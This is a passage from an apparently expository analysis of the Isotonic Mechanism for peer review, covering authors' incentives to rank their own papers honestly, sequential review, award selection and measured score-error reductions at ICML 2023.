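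| Is A at least 2 points better than B? | 6 and 5 | 6.5 and 4.5 | Same total, more spread out |
| Is A better than B? | 6 and 5 | 5.5 and 5.5 | Same total, less spread out |

Any author who wants higher scores gains by overstating the average when asked for it, and an author with a strictly convex payoff gains by exaggerating the gap between scores. Only asking which paper is better gives neither kind of author a reason to lie.

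The proof compares two answers an author could give. Without noise, the honest answer leaves the scores unchanged, while the false one moves them to the boundary between the two. So honesty is always best only if moving away from the boundary never lowers the author's payoff, whichever side the true values are on.

If the boundary runs through scores of 6 and 4, this is impossible, because any small step that raises the total or widens the gap has an opposite step that lowers the total or narrows the gap. But if it runs through 5 and 5, a step in either direction, towards 6 and 4 or towards 4 and 6, spreads the scores out. Every boundary must therefore consist of ties between two papers, which is where the answer to a pairwise comparison changes.

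A full ranking includes every pairwise comparison, so it is the most detailed information a conference can truthfully obtain in this way. Some questions built from comparisons still give an author a reason to lie. Suppose an author has three nearly equal papers and the conference asks only whether their order is exactly A, B, C. "No" is consistent with five of the six possible orders, so the mechanism usually leaves the raw scores unchanged after that answer. After a "yes", it usually averages some of them. An author who values squared scores would therefore answer "no" even if the true answer were "yes".

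A conference could ask for more than a ranking if it knew the author's payoff. If the payoff were exactly the sum of the squared scores, and the noise were independent and averaged zero, authors would truthfully report the ratios between their papers' true values. Without noise, reporting the true ratio of 2:1 for papers worth 8 and 4 gives a payoff of 80. Claiming 3:1 would change the scores to 8.4 and 2.8 and lower the payoff to 78.4. But an author who values only points above 5 would gain from the same lie, which would raise the payoff from 3 to 3.4. Conferences don't know each author's payoff, so they can't rely on authors to report these ratios truthfully.

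### Authors with one paper

An author with only one paper has nothing to compare it with, and Su proves that no informative question of this kind can guarantee a truthful answer. If the conference asks whether a paper is worth at least 6, an author whose paper is worth 5 can say yes and have its score raised to 6. Finer categories don't help, because an author whose paper falls just below any boundary can claim it is above.

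A conference could still adjust the score of an author's only paper using a co-author's ranking, if the co-author has other submissions.

These results count against proposals to correct review scores with authors' ratings or acceptance forecasts. Authors' forecasts at NeurIPS 2021 were far too optimistic even though nothing depended on them. If a conference used only the order the forecasts imply, authors would have a reason to get that order right. They could still inflate the percentages, because forecasts of 90% and 80% imply the same order as 30% and 20%.

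Su's impossibility results apply to methods that fit the scores to the author's answer and offer no other reward. A conference could also give prizes for accurate forecasts, but authors would weigh a prize against the value of getting a paper accepted.

### Authors who don't know the full order

An author with ten papers may know which two are best without being able to rank the other eight. Su shows that honesty is still optimal when an author only sorts papers into ranked groups, if the conference fixes the size of each group in advance. The conference could ask for the single best paper, or for the top third.

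The conference could also ask for separate rankings of different sets of papers. A professor might have each student rank the papers they worked on together, without comparing one student's papers with another's. The professor's payoff is a sum over all the papers, so honesty is best for each set separately.

Honesty is no longer guaranteed if authors choose the groups themselves. Yan and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rule out an author claiming that all their papers are equally good. The convexity assumption makes this claim attractive because a tie leaves the raw scores unchanged, while any adjustment would average scores, which never raises a convex payoff. In the earlier example with true values of 7 and 5, the true ranking had an average payoff of 81, but declaring a tie would give 82.

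The theorem therefore gives authors a reason to prefer a true ranking to a false one, but not to prefer it to submitting no ranking. Yan and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of groups, based on how many papers the author has. Guo and colleagues would assign a random ranking to anyone who doesn't submit one. This gives authors a reason to take part, but the random rankings contain no information about the papers.

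### Mistaken authors

Authors can also be wrong about the order. In the original 2021 paper, Su shows that if swapping misplaced pairs into the right order turns one wrong ranking into a more accurate but still wrong one, reporting the second is at least as good for the author as reporting the first. For example, if the true order is A, B, C, D, reporting B, A, C, D is at least as good as reporting B, A, D, C.

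Some wrong rankings have no such relationship to each other. Suppose papers A, B, C and D are worth 8, 7, 3 and 1. Without noise, the ranking A, D, C, B gives A an 8 and the others 3.67 each, while B, A, D, C gives two 7.5s and two 2s. An author who values only points above 7.5 would prefer the first ranking, but one who values squared scores would prefer the second.

Guo and colleagues prove that an author who has only estimates of the true values does best by ranking papers by those estimates, provided that the differences between the estimates and the coming review scores are exchangeable given everything the author knows. This condition can fail when an author expects one paper to divide reviewers. Suppose A will certainly get a 6, while B will get either a 9 or a 1 with equal probability. A has the higher expected score, 6 against 5. But if the author values only points above 8, putting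 A first would lower a possible 9 to 7.5, so the author does better by putting B first.

The "true" ranking in all these results is the order of the expected review scores, which may differ from the author's own opinion of the papers. An author who admires a paper that reviewers will probably dislike has a reason to rank it low. Such conflicts seem uncommon, since authors' rankings and acceptance forecasts at NeurIPS 2021 mostly put their papers in the same order.

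### When several authors rank the same papers

Most papers have several authors, so the best ranking for one author to report can depend on what the others report. Guo and colleagues first consider simple averaging for a group of authors who all wrote the same papers.

If Su's assumptions hold for every author, it is a Nash equilibrium for all of them to report honestly, so none can gain by changing only their own report. Each author's ranking affects only their share of the average. The honest co-authors' shares already have the papers in the right order, so the final scores stay as spread out as possible on average if the remaining author also reports the true ranking.

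There may be other equilibria in which everyone lies. Guo and colleagues give an example in which two co-authors get payoffs of 10 and 11 if both are honest, 3 and 4 if both submit the same false ranking, and 1 each if their rankings differ. An author who expects the other to submit the false ranking does better by submitting it too. But they prove that no equilibrium gives any author more than the honest one, and they cite evidence that people in such games often settle on the outcome that is best for everyone.

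Honest disagreement between co-authors is harder to deal with. Guo and colleagues describe two co-authors with three papers, A, B and C, whose true values are 7, 4 and 3. One co-author wrongly believes that C is the best and ranks the papers C, A, B. The other knows the correct order but can raise their expected payoff from 3.36 to 3.5 by reporting A, C, B instead. Such situations may be common, since co-authors often disagreed in the surveys. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may encourage co-authors to discuss their papers before ranking them.

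### Co-authors with different sets of papers

Simple averaging, which ICML 2026 chose, can reward lying when co-authors have different sets of papers, even if they all know the true order. Suppose Ada and Ben wrote paper X together and paper Y with Cara, and Cara also wrote paper Z alone. X, Y and Z are worth 9, 8 and 4, the reviewers score them correctly, and Cara values only points above 5.

| | Y's adjusted score | Z's adjusted score | Cara's payoff |
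|---|---|---|---|
| Cara ranks Y above Z | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Cara ranks Z above Y | 7.33 | 6 | 3.33 |

Cara's false ranking gives both papers a 6. That is Z's final score, because nobody else ranks it. But Ada's and Ben's rankings both leave Y at 8, so Y's average falls only to 7.33. Cara gains two points for Z and loses two thirds of a point for Y.

To prevent this, each author must have the same influence on every paper they compare. The blocks in the multi-owner strategy meet this condition, so it is again an equilibrium for every author to report honestly. The conference can still ask authors to rank all their papers, as long as it commits to ignoring comparisons between blocks.

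Dividing the papers into blocks can waste a lot of information. If each of three authors wrote a different pair of the same three papers, the conference could use only one of their three comparisons. Guo and colleagues prove that no truthful method based on averaging isotonic adjustments can use more comparisons than a suitable division into blocks. They leave open whether a different kind of method could do better.

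### Are authors' payoffs really convex?

Su argues that each increase in a review score is worth more to an author than the last, because scores measure quality, not quantity. Economists usually assume the opposite about additional units of a good. A higher score can turn a poster into a talk, which brings slightly more attention, while an even higher one can win an award that greatly increases the paper's impact. Guo and colleagues add that research is high-risk and high-reward, and that a few outstanding papers matter most.

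Wen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* with data from ICLR 2019–2023 and NeurIPS 2021–2023. They measured a score's value by the probability that a paper with that score was accepted, selected for a talk or given an award.

At ICLR, the probability of acceptance was near zero for low scores, rose steeply between about 4.5 and 6.5, and levelled off from about 7. The probability of being selected for a talk at ICLR 2022 rose steeply between about 7 and 9. An author who cares only about acceptance therefore has a convex payoff for weak papers but gains little from raising a 7 to an 8, and may do better by reporting a false ranking. Guo and colleagues accept that payoffs tend to flatten near the top, and defend convexity only for scores below the relevant threshold.

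Wen and colleagues found that the fitted probability of an award was convex over the whole range of scores. They fitted a logistic curve, which always bends upwards while the probability is below 50% and downwards above that, so the result shows only that no score made an award more likely than not. This is unsurprising when awards are so rare. For most authors, the prospect of an award probably matters much less than the prospect of acceptance.

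An author's utility doesn't need to be convex if they can nominate only one paper for an award and care only about that paper's adjusted score. Wen and colleagues prove that such an author has no reason to lie as long as a higher score is never worth less to them. When two papers have true values of 8 and 4 and their review scores have no noise, the nominated paper gets an 8 if the author ranks them honestly and a 6 if the author reverses them. With noise, the matched comparison in Su's proof shows that the highest adjusted score is never lower under the true ranking than under a false one.

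Authors also have a reason to take part, because the mechanism never lowers the score of the paper they rank first. But the guarantee no longer applies if the same ranking affects which papers the conference accepts, since authors then care about the scores of their other papers too.

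## When would misreporting pay, and can the rules prevent it?

Su's proof that honesty is an author's best strategy assumes a convex payoff, which an author who only wants as many acceptances as possible doesn't have. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su, 2023) gives a small example of how such an author could exploit the Isotonic Mechanism.

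### How a strong paper can carry weak ones

Papers A, B and C have true values of 2, −1 and −1, measured from the acceptance cutoff. With a cutoff of 6 on a ten-point scale, these values would be 8, 5 and 5. The reviewers score all three correctly, and the conference accepts every paper with an adjusted score of at least 0.

| Author's ranking | A | B | C | Papers accepted | Total value of accepted papers |
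|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (true) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A scores two points above the cutoff, and B and C each score one point below it. The true ranking agrees with the scores, so reporting it changes nothing and only A gets in. If the author ranks A last, the mechanism averages all three scores, which puts every paper at the cutoff, and the conference accepts them all. The conference would have done better to ignore the ranking, because only A reaches the cutoff on its raw score.

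The author knows the correct order and there is no noise, so only the convexity assumption fails. Raising a paper's score from −1 to 0 gains an acceptance, but raising it further to 2 adds nothing. If the author instead valued each point above 0, the payoff would be convex, and the author would get 2 from the true ranking and nothing from putting A last.

Ranking A last is risky because the average is exactly at the cutoff. If the cutoff were slightly higher, the author would have no papers accepted. The next table adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.87 points, as in the earlier example with three reviewers per paper.

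| Author's ranking | Expected acceptances | Chance that A gets in | Expected total value of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (true) | 1.2 | 99% | 1.8 |
| B, A, C | 1.7 | 80% | 0.7 |
| B, C, A | 1.5 | 49% | 0.0 |
| None (raw scores) | 1.2 | 99% | 1.7 |

Both false rankings still increase the expected number of acceptances, but they put the author's best paper, A, at risk. An author who cares mainly about A, or hopes it will be selected for a talk, would do better to rank the papers honestly.

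### How close are real conferences to a cutoff?

Su and colleagues write that acceptance largely depends on whether a paper's score passes a threshold, such as the top 20% of submissions, though conferences rarely decide by a cutoff alone.

Wen and colleagues' data suggest that acceptance decisions fairly closely resemble a single score cutoff. They fitted a curve that predicts acceptance at ICLR 2022 from a paper's average score alone. Using the curve to predict each decision amounts to applying such a cutoff, and it was right 90% of the time. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because predicting rejection for every paper would also be right most of the time.

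An author can still gain from a false ranking when the cutoff is blurred. Suppose a paper's chance of acceptance is 5% at a score of 4.5, 50% at 5.5 and 95% at 6.5, roughly the range in which the ICLR curve was steepest. An author with papers scored 8, 5 and 5 can expect about 1.4 acceptances by ranking them truthfully. Ranking the best paper last would change all three scores to 6 and raise the expected acceptances to about 2.4. This assumes that area chairs treat adjusted scores the same as raw ones. An area chair who read the reviews of the two weaker papers might still reject them.

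### Other reasons to misreport

The Journal of the American Statistical Association published the ICML 2023 study with comments from other researchers. Several commentators, including Sanmi Koyejo and Andreas Haupt, worried about authors who want to maximise acceptances. Xiao-Li Meng described the same problem as a strong paper subsidising the same author's weaker ones. The commentators also raised motives for misreporting that are unrelated to a cutoff.

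Ying Wang and Mengye Ren pointed out that authors may favour papers on which they are the first author. Others expected senior researchers to favour students who are about to graduate. This breaks a different assumption of the theorem, that an author values every paper's score equally. Suppose reviewers give a postdoc's paper a 7 and a graduating student's paper a 5, and the professor who co-wrote both counts the student's points double. The true ranking is worth 7 + 2 × 5 = 17 to the professor. Ranking the student's paper first gives both papers a 6, which is worth 6 + 2 × 6 = 18. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a professor who ranks many papers from one lab could use part of the conference's review process to divide up acceptances within the lab.

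Authors may also be thinking about the next conference. Su and colleagues give the example of an author who wants to publish a weak paper now and is willing to hold back a stronger one, which should have little trouble getting in later.

Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, object that the theorem treats ranking as a one-off event, whereas conferences take place every year and authors could try different strategies to see what works. Repetition alone wouldn't give authors a reason to lie if the theorem's assumptions held every year and past rankings had no later consequences, because honesty would be the best choice each time. But authors whose payoffs don't fit the assumptions could learn over time which strategies suit them. One author learns little from a few noisy decisions a year, but authors can copy each other, and Zhang and colleagues have already published a strategy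 that works against a cutoff.

Finally, authors might submit extra papers just to change the ranking. Wang and Ren note that generative AI makes such filler easy to produce. The theorem covers how authors rank a given set of papers, but not which papers they submit. A filler paper ranked last never lowers the adjusted score of another paper by the same author, and it occasionally raises one. For example, if an author's serious paper gets a 5 and the filler gets a lucky 6, the mechanism gives both a 5.5.

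### How Su and colleagues reply

Su and colleagues accept these concerns and argue that the incentives depend on how a conference uses the rankings. If adjusted scores only flag papers for a closer look, as at ICML 2026, a false ranking has a weaker and less predictable effect than if the scores decide acceptance. In the example with papers A, B and C, ranking A last would create large discrepancies for all three papers. The area chair might then look more closely at the two weak papers, which their author would want to avoid.

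They also want evidence from conferences where rankings have consequences. They suggest that the best test would be a randomised experiment in which a conference uses only some authors' rankings in its decisions. If ranking is optional, the authors who take part may differ from those who don't. Making it compulsory, or encouraging a random selection of authors to take part, would help researchers measure that difference. Su and colleagues describe ICML 2026 as the first deployment in which rankings matter and say more such deployments will be needed.

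The existing evidence on how authors would behave comes from the ICML 2023 survey, in which 59.4% expected to give the same ranking if it counted. This is mildly reassuring at best, because authors were only predicting their own behaviour, and many may not have thought about how they could benefit from a false ranking. But the other 40.6% weren't necessarily planning to lie. Some may have been undecided, or may have meant that they would think harder about a ranking that counted.

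### Sequential review

Zhang and colleagues propose a different rule, under which putting a strong paper at the bottom of the list doesn't help the papers above it. The conference reviews an author's papers in the order the author gives. In the simplest version, it continues until it rejects one, then rejects the rest without reviewing them.

Suppose an author submits papers A, B and C, and the reviews are accurate. If the author honestly ranks them in that order, the conference accepts A, reviews and rejects B, and then rejects C without reviewing it. If the author puts B first, the conference rejects B and then rejects the other two without reviewing them, so even A is not accepted.

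Honesty also pays when reviews are noisy. Suppose an author has two papers, with a 60% and a 30% chance of acceptance if reviewed.

| Order | First paper accepted | Second paper accepted | Expected acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better paper first | 60% | 60% × 30% = 18% | 0.78 |
| Worse paper first | 30% | 30% × 60% = 18% | 0.48 |

The second paper is accepted only if both papers pass, and the chance of that is the same in either order. The author should therefore give the guaranteed review to the better paper.

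The general proof starts from a false ranking and swaps two neighbouring papers that are in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues match each case with one in which the noise in the two reviews is also swapped. They then show that every paper accepted under the wrong order can be paired with one at least as good that is accepted under the corrected order. Repeating such swaps leads to the true ranking, and no swap makes the author worse off.

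### What sequential review assumes

The author's payoff must be the sum of the rewards from accepted papers. Each reward depends on the paper's true value, not its score. The reasoning is that the benefits of publication, such as citations, depend on how useful other people find the paper. The reward can't be negative, and it can't fall as the paper's value rises. An author who values every acceptance equally meets these conditions, so they are much more realistic than assuming a convex payoff.

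Authors can have noisy impressions of their papers' true values, as long as the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every paper. The noise in the reviews must meet the same conditions. The theorem also assumes that the conference decides on each reviewed paper using only that paper's score. A conference with a fixed number of places makes authors compete with each other, although a single author has little effect on the cutoff when there are thousands of papers.

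Sequential review doesn't prevent favouritism. A professor who cares more about a graduating student's paper than about a better one still has a reason to put the student's paper first.

### Less strict versions

Stopping after one rejection is harsh on authors with several good papers. If each of three papers has an 80% chance of acceptance when reviewed, the third has only a 51% chance overall, because the conference must first accept the other two. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe two gentler versions.

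In the coin-flip version, the conference always reviews the next paper after an acceptance. After a rejection, it reviews the next paper with a probability that depends on the rejected paper's score. Authors have no reason to lie as long as a higher score never reduces a paper's own chance of acceptance or the next paper's chance of review. The simplest form has two cutoffs, a higher one for accepting a paper and a lower one for reviewing the next one after a rejection.

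In the credit-pool version, each author starts with some credit. Good reviews add to it, bad reviews reduce it, and the conference stops reviewing the author's papers when the credit falls below zero. Suppose an author starts with 1 credit, and each paper adds its score minus 5. Papers that score 6, 5, 4 and 3, in that order, take the credit to 2, 2, 1 and −1, so the conference reviews all four. In the reverse order, the first paper takes the credit to −1 and the conference reviews none of the others. For the proof to work, a higher score must always add more credit, and each extra point of score must add at least as much credit as the one before.

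Apparently harmless changes to the rules can give authors a reason to lie again. Suppose the conference reviews an author's papers in pairs and continues as long as it accepts at least one paper from each pair. An author with two outstanding papers and four borderline ones can almost guarantee that all six are reviewed by splitting the outstanding papers between the first two pairs, instead of honestly ranking both first. A cap on the credit pool causes a similar problem. If one outstanding paper fills the pool, the author gains by saving the next until some weaker papers have used up the credit.

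### What would a conference gain?

Zhang and colleagues measured a conference's success by the total true value of the papers it accepts, with bad papers lowering the total. In simulations with normally distributed noise, they compared the two-cutoff version with ordinary review and with the Isotonic Mechanism. They treated the Isotonic Mechanism's result as an upper limit and gave it the true rankings, although authors in this setting would have a reason to lie. For authors with more than three papers, sequential review achieved over 40% of the possible improvement. It helped most when authors had many papers, the papers were weak and the reviews were noisy.

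The researchers fitted a second model to ICLR data from 2021 to 2023, with three whole-number scores per paper. In this model, sequential review needed over 20% fewer reviews than ordinary review to accept papers of the same total value. The reduction grew over the three years as more authors submitted several papers.

These results are probably optimistic, because the simulated authors knew exactly how good their papers were, whereas real co-authors often disagree about how to rank their papers. The ICLR model also treated papers' average review scores as their true values. Those averages include noise, so they exaggerate how much papers differ.

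Sequential review also gives authors more reason to write a few good papers instead of many weak ones. Su and Su warn that noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers, hoping to get lucky. If an author cares only about the number of acceptances, one paper with a 60% chance is worth as much under ordinary review as two with a 30% chance each. Under the simplest sequential rule, the two weaker papers are worth only 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39 acceptances. Zhang and colleagues prove that an author who would choose extra strong papers over extra weak ones under ordinary review would make the same choice under this rule. Adding weak papers at the bottom of the list still can't hurt the author, but those papers are less likely to be reviewed.

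### Delays and co-authors

Reviewing papers one after another takes time. In the strictest form, the conference needs one round of review for each paper on the longest list, and seven authors at ICML 2023 had at least twenty submissions. The conference could instead review everything at once and apply the sequential rule only to the decisions. That would avoid the delay, but it would not reduce the number of reviews, and the conference would have to reject some papers that had good reviews.

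Zhang and colleagues suggest a compromise with two phases:

1. Each author's top three papers, or the top half of a longer list, get two reviews each. The others get one.
2. If a paper gets two negative reviews, the conference rejects it and everything the author ranked below it.
3. The remaining papers get more reviews, up to four each, and the conference decides on them in sequence.

For an author with eight papers, the first phase takes 12 reviews. If the third-ranked paper gets two negative reviews, the conference rejects that paper and the five ranked below it, then assigns four more reviews to the top two, for a total of 16 reviews instead of 32. The truthfulness theorem doesn't directly cover this design, because papers in the lower half start with fewer reviews, which makes their scores noisier.

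Co-authorship is a bigger problem. The theorem assumes that each paper has one author, so Zhang and colleagues would assign every paper to one of its authors and use only that person's ranking. First authors may know a paper best, but many have fewer than three submissions, which leaves little to rank. Assigning papers to the author with the most submissions would provide more comparisons. But a student's only paper could then be tenth on a supervisor's list, and the conference might reject it unread because of papers the student didn't work on.

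### Choosing the best papers

Wen and colleagues keep the Isotonic Mechanism but use it only for awards. They show that for authors with a single nomination, truthful reporting doesn't require a convex payoff. The payoff can jump at a cutoff, such as the score needed to get on a shortlist.

Authors again have a reason to misreport if each can nominate two papers and wants as many as possible on the shortlist. In the example with papers A, B and C and a shortlist cutoff of 0, ranking the papers B, A, C would get two of them onto the shortlist instead of one.

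The procedure has three steps:

1. Authors rank their papers. After the acceptance decisions, each author's highest-ranked accepted paper becomes a candidate. Authors with only one accepted paper nominate that one.
2. The organisers adjust the scores with the multi-owner strategy, using the greedy method to divide the papers into blocks.
3. The award committee sees the candidates' raw and adjusted scores, reads the papers and makes the final choice.

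Wen and colleagues recommend hiding the rankings themselves from the committee. With a limit of one nomination, the theorem holds whether or not the committee sees them, but hiding them gave more reliable results in simulations.

### How well did it work in simulations?

Wen and colleagues simulated conferences with two patterns of co-authorship, one random and one copied from ICLR 2021. A paper's true quality was the ability of its best author plus some random variation, and its review score was that quality plus more noise. In some runs, authors with more papers also tended to write better ones. The researchers used different methods to pick one or ten winners and compared the winners' average true quality with that of the best papers.

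In every setting, choosing among nominated papers by adjusted score beat choosing papers by raw score. The advantage grew as reviews became noisier. It was smaller with the ICLR pattern than with the random one, where authors shared more papers and so provided more comparisons. Allowing each author five nominations instead of one made the results slightly worse.

Giving the rankings more weight sometimes made the selection worse. One method put papers that all their authors ranked first at the top of the list and used adjusted scores only to break ties. It usually did well, but it did worse than raw scores in runs that used the ICLR pattern, had ten winners to pick, and had prolific authors writing better papers. In those runs, one author often had several of the ten best papers, but the method never picked two by the same person as long as there were enough unanimous favourites, because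 an author can rank only one paper first.

As in the simulations of sequential review, all authors knew the true quality of their papers, so co-authors never disagreed. The results show how much honest, fully informed rankings could help, not how much a real award committee would gain. The theorem also doesn't cover a professor who would rather see a student's paper win than a better paper.

Su and colleagues suggest a more cautious use of rankings for awards. The committee would choose winners without seeing any rankings, and a few program chairs outside the committee would then check how the authors had ranked them. If its authors had ranked a proposed winner low, the chairs could ask the committee to gather more evidence before making the award. Su and colleagues prefer rankings to adjusted scores here because the Isotonic Mechanism makes scores more accurate for authors with many papers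 than for those with few, which makes it hard to compare candidates fairly.

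## Did self-rankings make the ICML 2023 scores more accurate?

Authors' rankings brought the ICML 2023 scores closer to what other reviewers thought of the same papers. The Isotonic Mechanism reduced the squared error by roughly a fifth to a quarter, depending on how it combined co-authors' rankings, which is too large a drop to be due to chance. But the mechanism works by averaging scores across an author's papers, and averaging noisy scores can reduce error even when the ranking is arbitrary. Su and colleagues compared the authors' rankings with no ranking, not with random ones, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from what authors know.

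### Measuring error without knowing the true score

Su and colleagues picked one of each paper's reviews at random and used its score as the raw score. They used the average of the paper's other review scores as a stand-in for its expected review score. They then ran the mechanism on the raw scores, using the rankings from their survey, and measured how far the raw and adjusted scores were from the stand-in.

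Suppose an author ranks paper A above paper B. Reviewers gave A scores of 4, 7 and 6, and they gave B scores of 6, 5 and 3. The random draw picks A's 4 and B's 6, which contradict the ranking, so the mechanism gives both papers a 5.

| | A | B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the remaining reviews | 6.5 | 4 | |
| Raw score | 4 | 6 | 5.13 |
| Adjusted score | 5 | 5 | 1.63 |

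The remaining reviews are noisy too, so these errors are too large. If the remaining reviews are independent of the score under test and right on average, then

expected squared error against the remaining reviews = expected squared error against the true value + variance of the remaining reviews' average

The last term is the same for the raw and the adjusted score, so it cancels when we subtract one error from the other. The difference between the two measured errors is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference between the true errors. This doesn't work for absolute errors, where the noise in the remaining reviews doesn't add a constant.

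The test needs at least two reviews per paper, which left 2,530 of the 2,592 ranked papers.

### Smaller errors with every strategy

Su and colleagues tested all three ways of combining co-authors' rankings.

| Scores | Squared error | Change | 95% confidence interval for the reduction | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2.57 | | | 1.26 |
| Simple averaging | 1.97 | −23.5% | 0.52 to 0.69 | 1.10 |
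| Greedy | 2.02 | −21.3% | 0.46 to 0.63 | 1.11 |
| Multi-owner | 2.07 | −19.4% | 0.42 to 0.58 | 1.12 |

Even the 99% intervals are all well above zero; the lowest starts at 0.39. They may be slightly too narrow because the adjusted scores of one author's papers depend on each other, but that couldn't account for an effect of this size. Su and colleagues also repeated the random draw six times and got almost the same results.

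The percentages understate the reduction in true error, because the measured error includes noise in the remaining reviews. Ranked papers had 3.08 reviews on average, so a single review's score was usually compared with the average of two others. If each review has a noise variance of σ², the measured error of a raw score is σ² + σ²/2, or 1.5σ². A measured error of 2.57 then implies a true error, σ², of about 1.7. The reduction of 0.60 from simple averaging would be about 35% of the true error.

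The improvement was smaller after rebuttal. The error fell from 2.20 for raw scores to 1.78 with simple averaging (a 19.1% reduction), 1.84 with the greedy strategy (16.2%) and 1.86 with the multi-owner strategy (15.4%). The test is less reliable here because reviewers have read each other's comments, which may have made their scores more similar. If so, a raw score shares some of its error with the reviews used to check it and looks more accurate than it is. Averaging it with another paper's score dilutes the shared error, so the test probably understates the benefit of adjustment after rebuttal.

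Su and colleagues also ran the test with the average of two random reviews as the raw score, to get closer to the averages that conferences use. The error fell from 2.66 to 2.31 with simple averaging, 2.34 with the greedy strategy and 2.36 with the multi-owner strategy. They report reductions of 9.4%, 8.3% and 7.6%, but the errors imply 13%, 12% and 11%.

Either way, the drop from 23.5% looks worse than it is. A paper with three reviews has only one left for the comparison, so about two thirds of the measured error comes from noise in that review, compared with one third in the main test. As a share of the true error, the reduction would be between 28% and 39%.

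Using only the rankings of more experienced authors made little difference. When Su and colleagues dropped the rankings of 481 authors who were neither reviewers nor area chairs at ICML 2023, the reduction in error with the greedy strategy rose from 21.3% to 22.5%. The improvement in accuracy was smaller for papers with many authors, perhaps because their authors disagree more.

### Would the conference have chosen better papers?

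Adjusted scores would have changed some decisions. Among the ranked papers, the top 20% by raw score and the top 20% by adjusted score (with the greedy strategy) had 78% of their papers in common. For the top 5%, the overlap was 71%.

To see whether the changes were improvements, Su and colleagues looked at 81 ranked papers that ICML had accepted for talks. The 81 papers with the highest adjusted scores included 32 of those papers, and the 81 with the highest raw scores included 31.

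Su and colleagues emphasise that the adjusted scores picked out eight of these papers that the raw scores missed. But the raw scores must have picked out seven that the adjusted scores missed, so the net gain was one paper. The comparison somewhat favours the raw scores, because the people choosing papers for talks could see those but not the adjusted ones. Still, it provides almost no evidence that adjustment helps find the best papers.

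Squared error can fall a lot while the number of talks found barely changes. Squared error measures how far scores are from the truth, and a conference mostly needs to know which papers are better. If every score is too extreme, pulling them all halfway towards the conference average can greatly reduce the error without changing the order of any two papers.

### What an arbitrary ranking would achieve

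Suppose an author has two equally good papers whose scores have independent noise with variance σ². The total expected squared error of the raw scores is 2σ². If the conference replaced both scores with their average, each would have an expected squared error of σ²/2, for a total of σ².

With an arbitrary ranking, the mechanism does this about half the time, whenever the ranking contradicts the reviewers. The total expected error is therefore

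½ × 2σ² + ½ × σ² = 1.5σ²

That is 25% less than with raw scores, as Guo and colleagues' formula for equally good papers predicts.

Soloff, Guntuboyina and Pitman (2018), in *Distribution-free properties of isotonic regression*, prove that the formula doesn't require noise that follows a bell curve. It holds for any exchangeable noise that averages zero, which could include the noise in whole-number review scores. If the noise in any two of an author's scores has a correlation of ρ, for example because the author works on a fashionable topic, the total becomes

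σ² × (ρ*n* + (1 − ρ)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*))

Averaging can't remove noise that all the papers share. If the noise in two papers' scores had a correlation of 0.2, an arbitrary ranking of the papers would reduce the error by 20%, compared with 25% if the noise were uncorrelated.

### Comparing this with the authors who had two papers

In their rejoinder, Su and colleagues report separate results for authors who ranked exactly two papers. For this group, the measured squared error was 2.55 with raw scores and 2.17 with adjusted scores, a reduction of 14.9%.

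We can calculate what an arbitrary ranking would have done, assuming that each author's two papers are equally good, that every paper has exactly three reviews, and that the noise is independent with the same variance for every review. The raw error is then σ² for the review under test plus σ²/2 for the two reviews used to check it. Setting 1.5σ² equal to 2.55 gives σ² = 1.70. An arbitrary ranking removes a quarter of the first part:

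¾ × 1.70 + ½ × 1.70 = 2.13

So under these assumptions, an arbitrary ranking would have reduced the measured error by 16.7%, slightly more than the authors' actual rankings did.

The assumption that the papers are equally good favours the arbitrary ranking. If the true values differ by a gap *d*, averaging the scores moves each paper *d*/2 away from its true value, which adds *d*²/4 to its expected squared error. A ranking chosen by a coin toss leads to averaging half the time, so each paper's expected error is

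¾σ² + *d*²/8

Ranking two papers by coin toss would reduce the error below the raw σ² if they are less than about 1.4σ apart. With single reviews and σ² = 1.70, that is about 1.8 points.

To estimate how much papers differ, we can use Arbuzov and colleagues' estimate for ICLR 2023, a correlation of 0.27 between two reviews of the same paper. With σ² = 1.70, this implies that the papers' true values have a variance of about 0.63, so the squared gap between the true values of two randomly chosen papers averages about 1.26. The table shows the measured error that each method would then give. The figure for correct rankings of unequal papers also assumes that true values and noise are normally distributed.

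| Method | Two equally good papers | Two randomly chosen papers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Mechanism with a coin-toss ranking | 2.13 | 2.28 |
| Mechanism with the correct ranking | 2.13 | 2.21 |
| Both papers get their average score | 1.70 | 2.01 |

The reported error of 2.17 lies between the results for equally good and randomly chosen papers. That is plausible, because papers by one author are probably more alike than two random papers. But even for randomly chosen papers, ranking by coin toss provides about four fifths of the benefit of a correct ranking. The two differ by only 0.07 points, while the 95% confidence interval for the whole dataset is 0.17 points wide. We can therefore learn very little from these authors' result about whether they ranked their papers correctly.

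The last row of the table also shows a limitation of the measure. Ignoring the author's ranking and giving both papers their average score would produce a lower measured error than the mechanism, even if the mechanism had a perfect ranking. Giving every paper in the conference the same average score would reduce the error further, to about 1.5. But neither method would help a conference choose between the author's two papers.

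The comparison with 2.17 is only approximate, because the adjusted scores for papers by authors with two papers also average in results from their co-authors, some of whom ranked many more papers. When Su and colleagues divided long rankings into smaller blocks by topic, the error for authors with two papers fell from 2.17 to 2.10, presumably because their co-authors' longer rankings had changed.

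The longest rankings came from two authors who ranked 17 papers each. For them, the measured error fell from 2.16 to 1.00. By the same calculation, an arbitrary ranking would have reduced it to about 1.01 if each author's papers were all equally good. This close match must be partly luck, since there were only two such authors and their papers surely weren't all equally good. But it means that the mechanism's larger error reduction for long rankings, which Su and Su present as evidence that more rankings can reduce errors further, doesn't show that authors with many papers rank them well.

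### Why the ranking matters more when there are more reviews

Testing the mechanism on single reviews makes arbitrary rankings look unusually useful, because single reviews are noisy. A conference would average about three reviews before adjusting the scores. The next table keeps the same assumptions about how much papers differ and shows the expected change in true squared error for an author with two randomly chosen papers.

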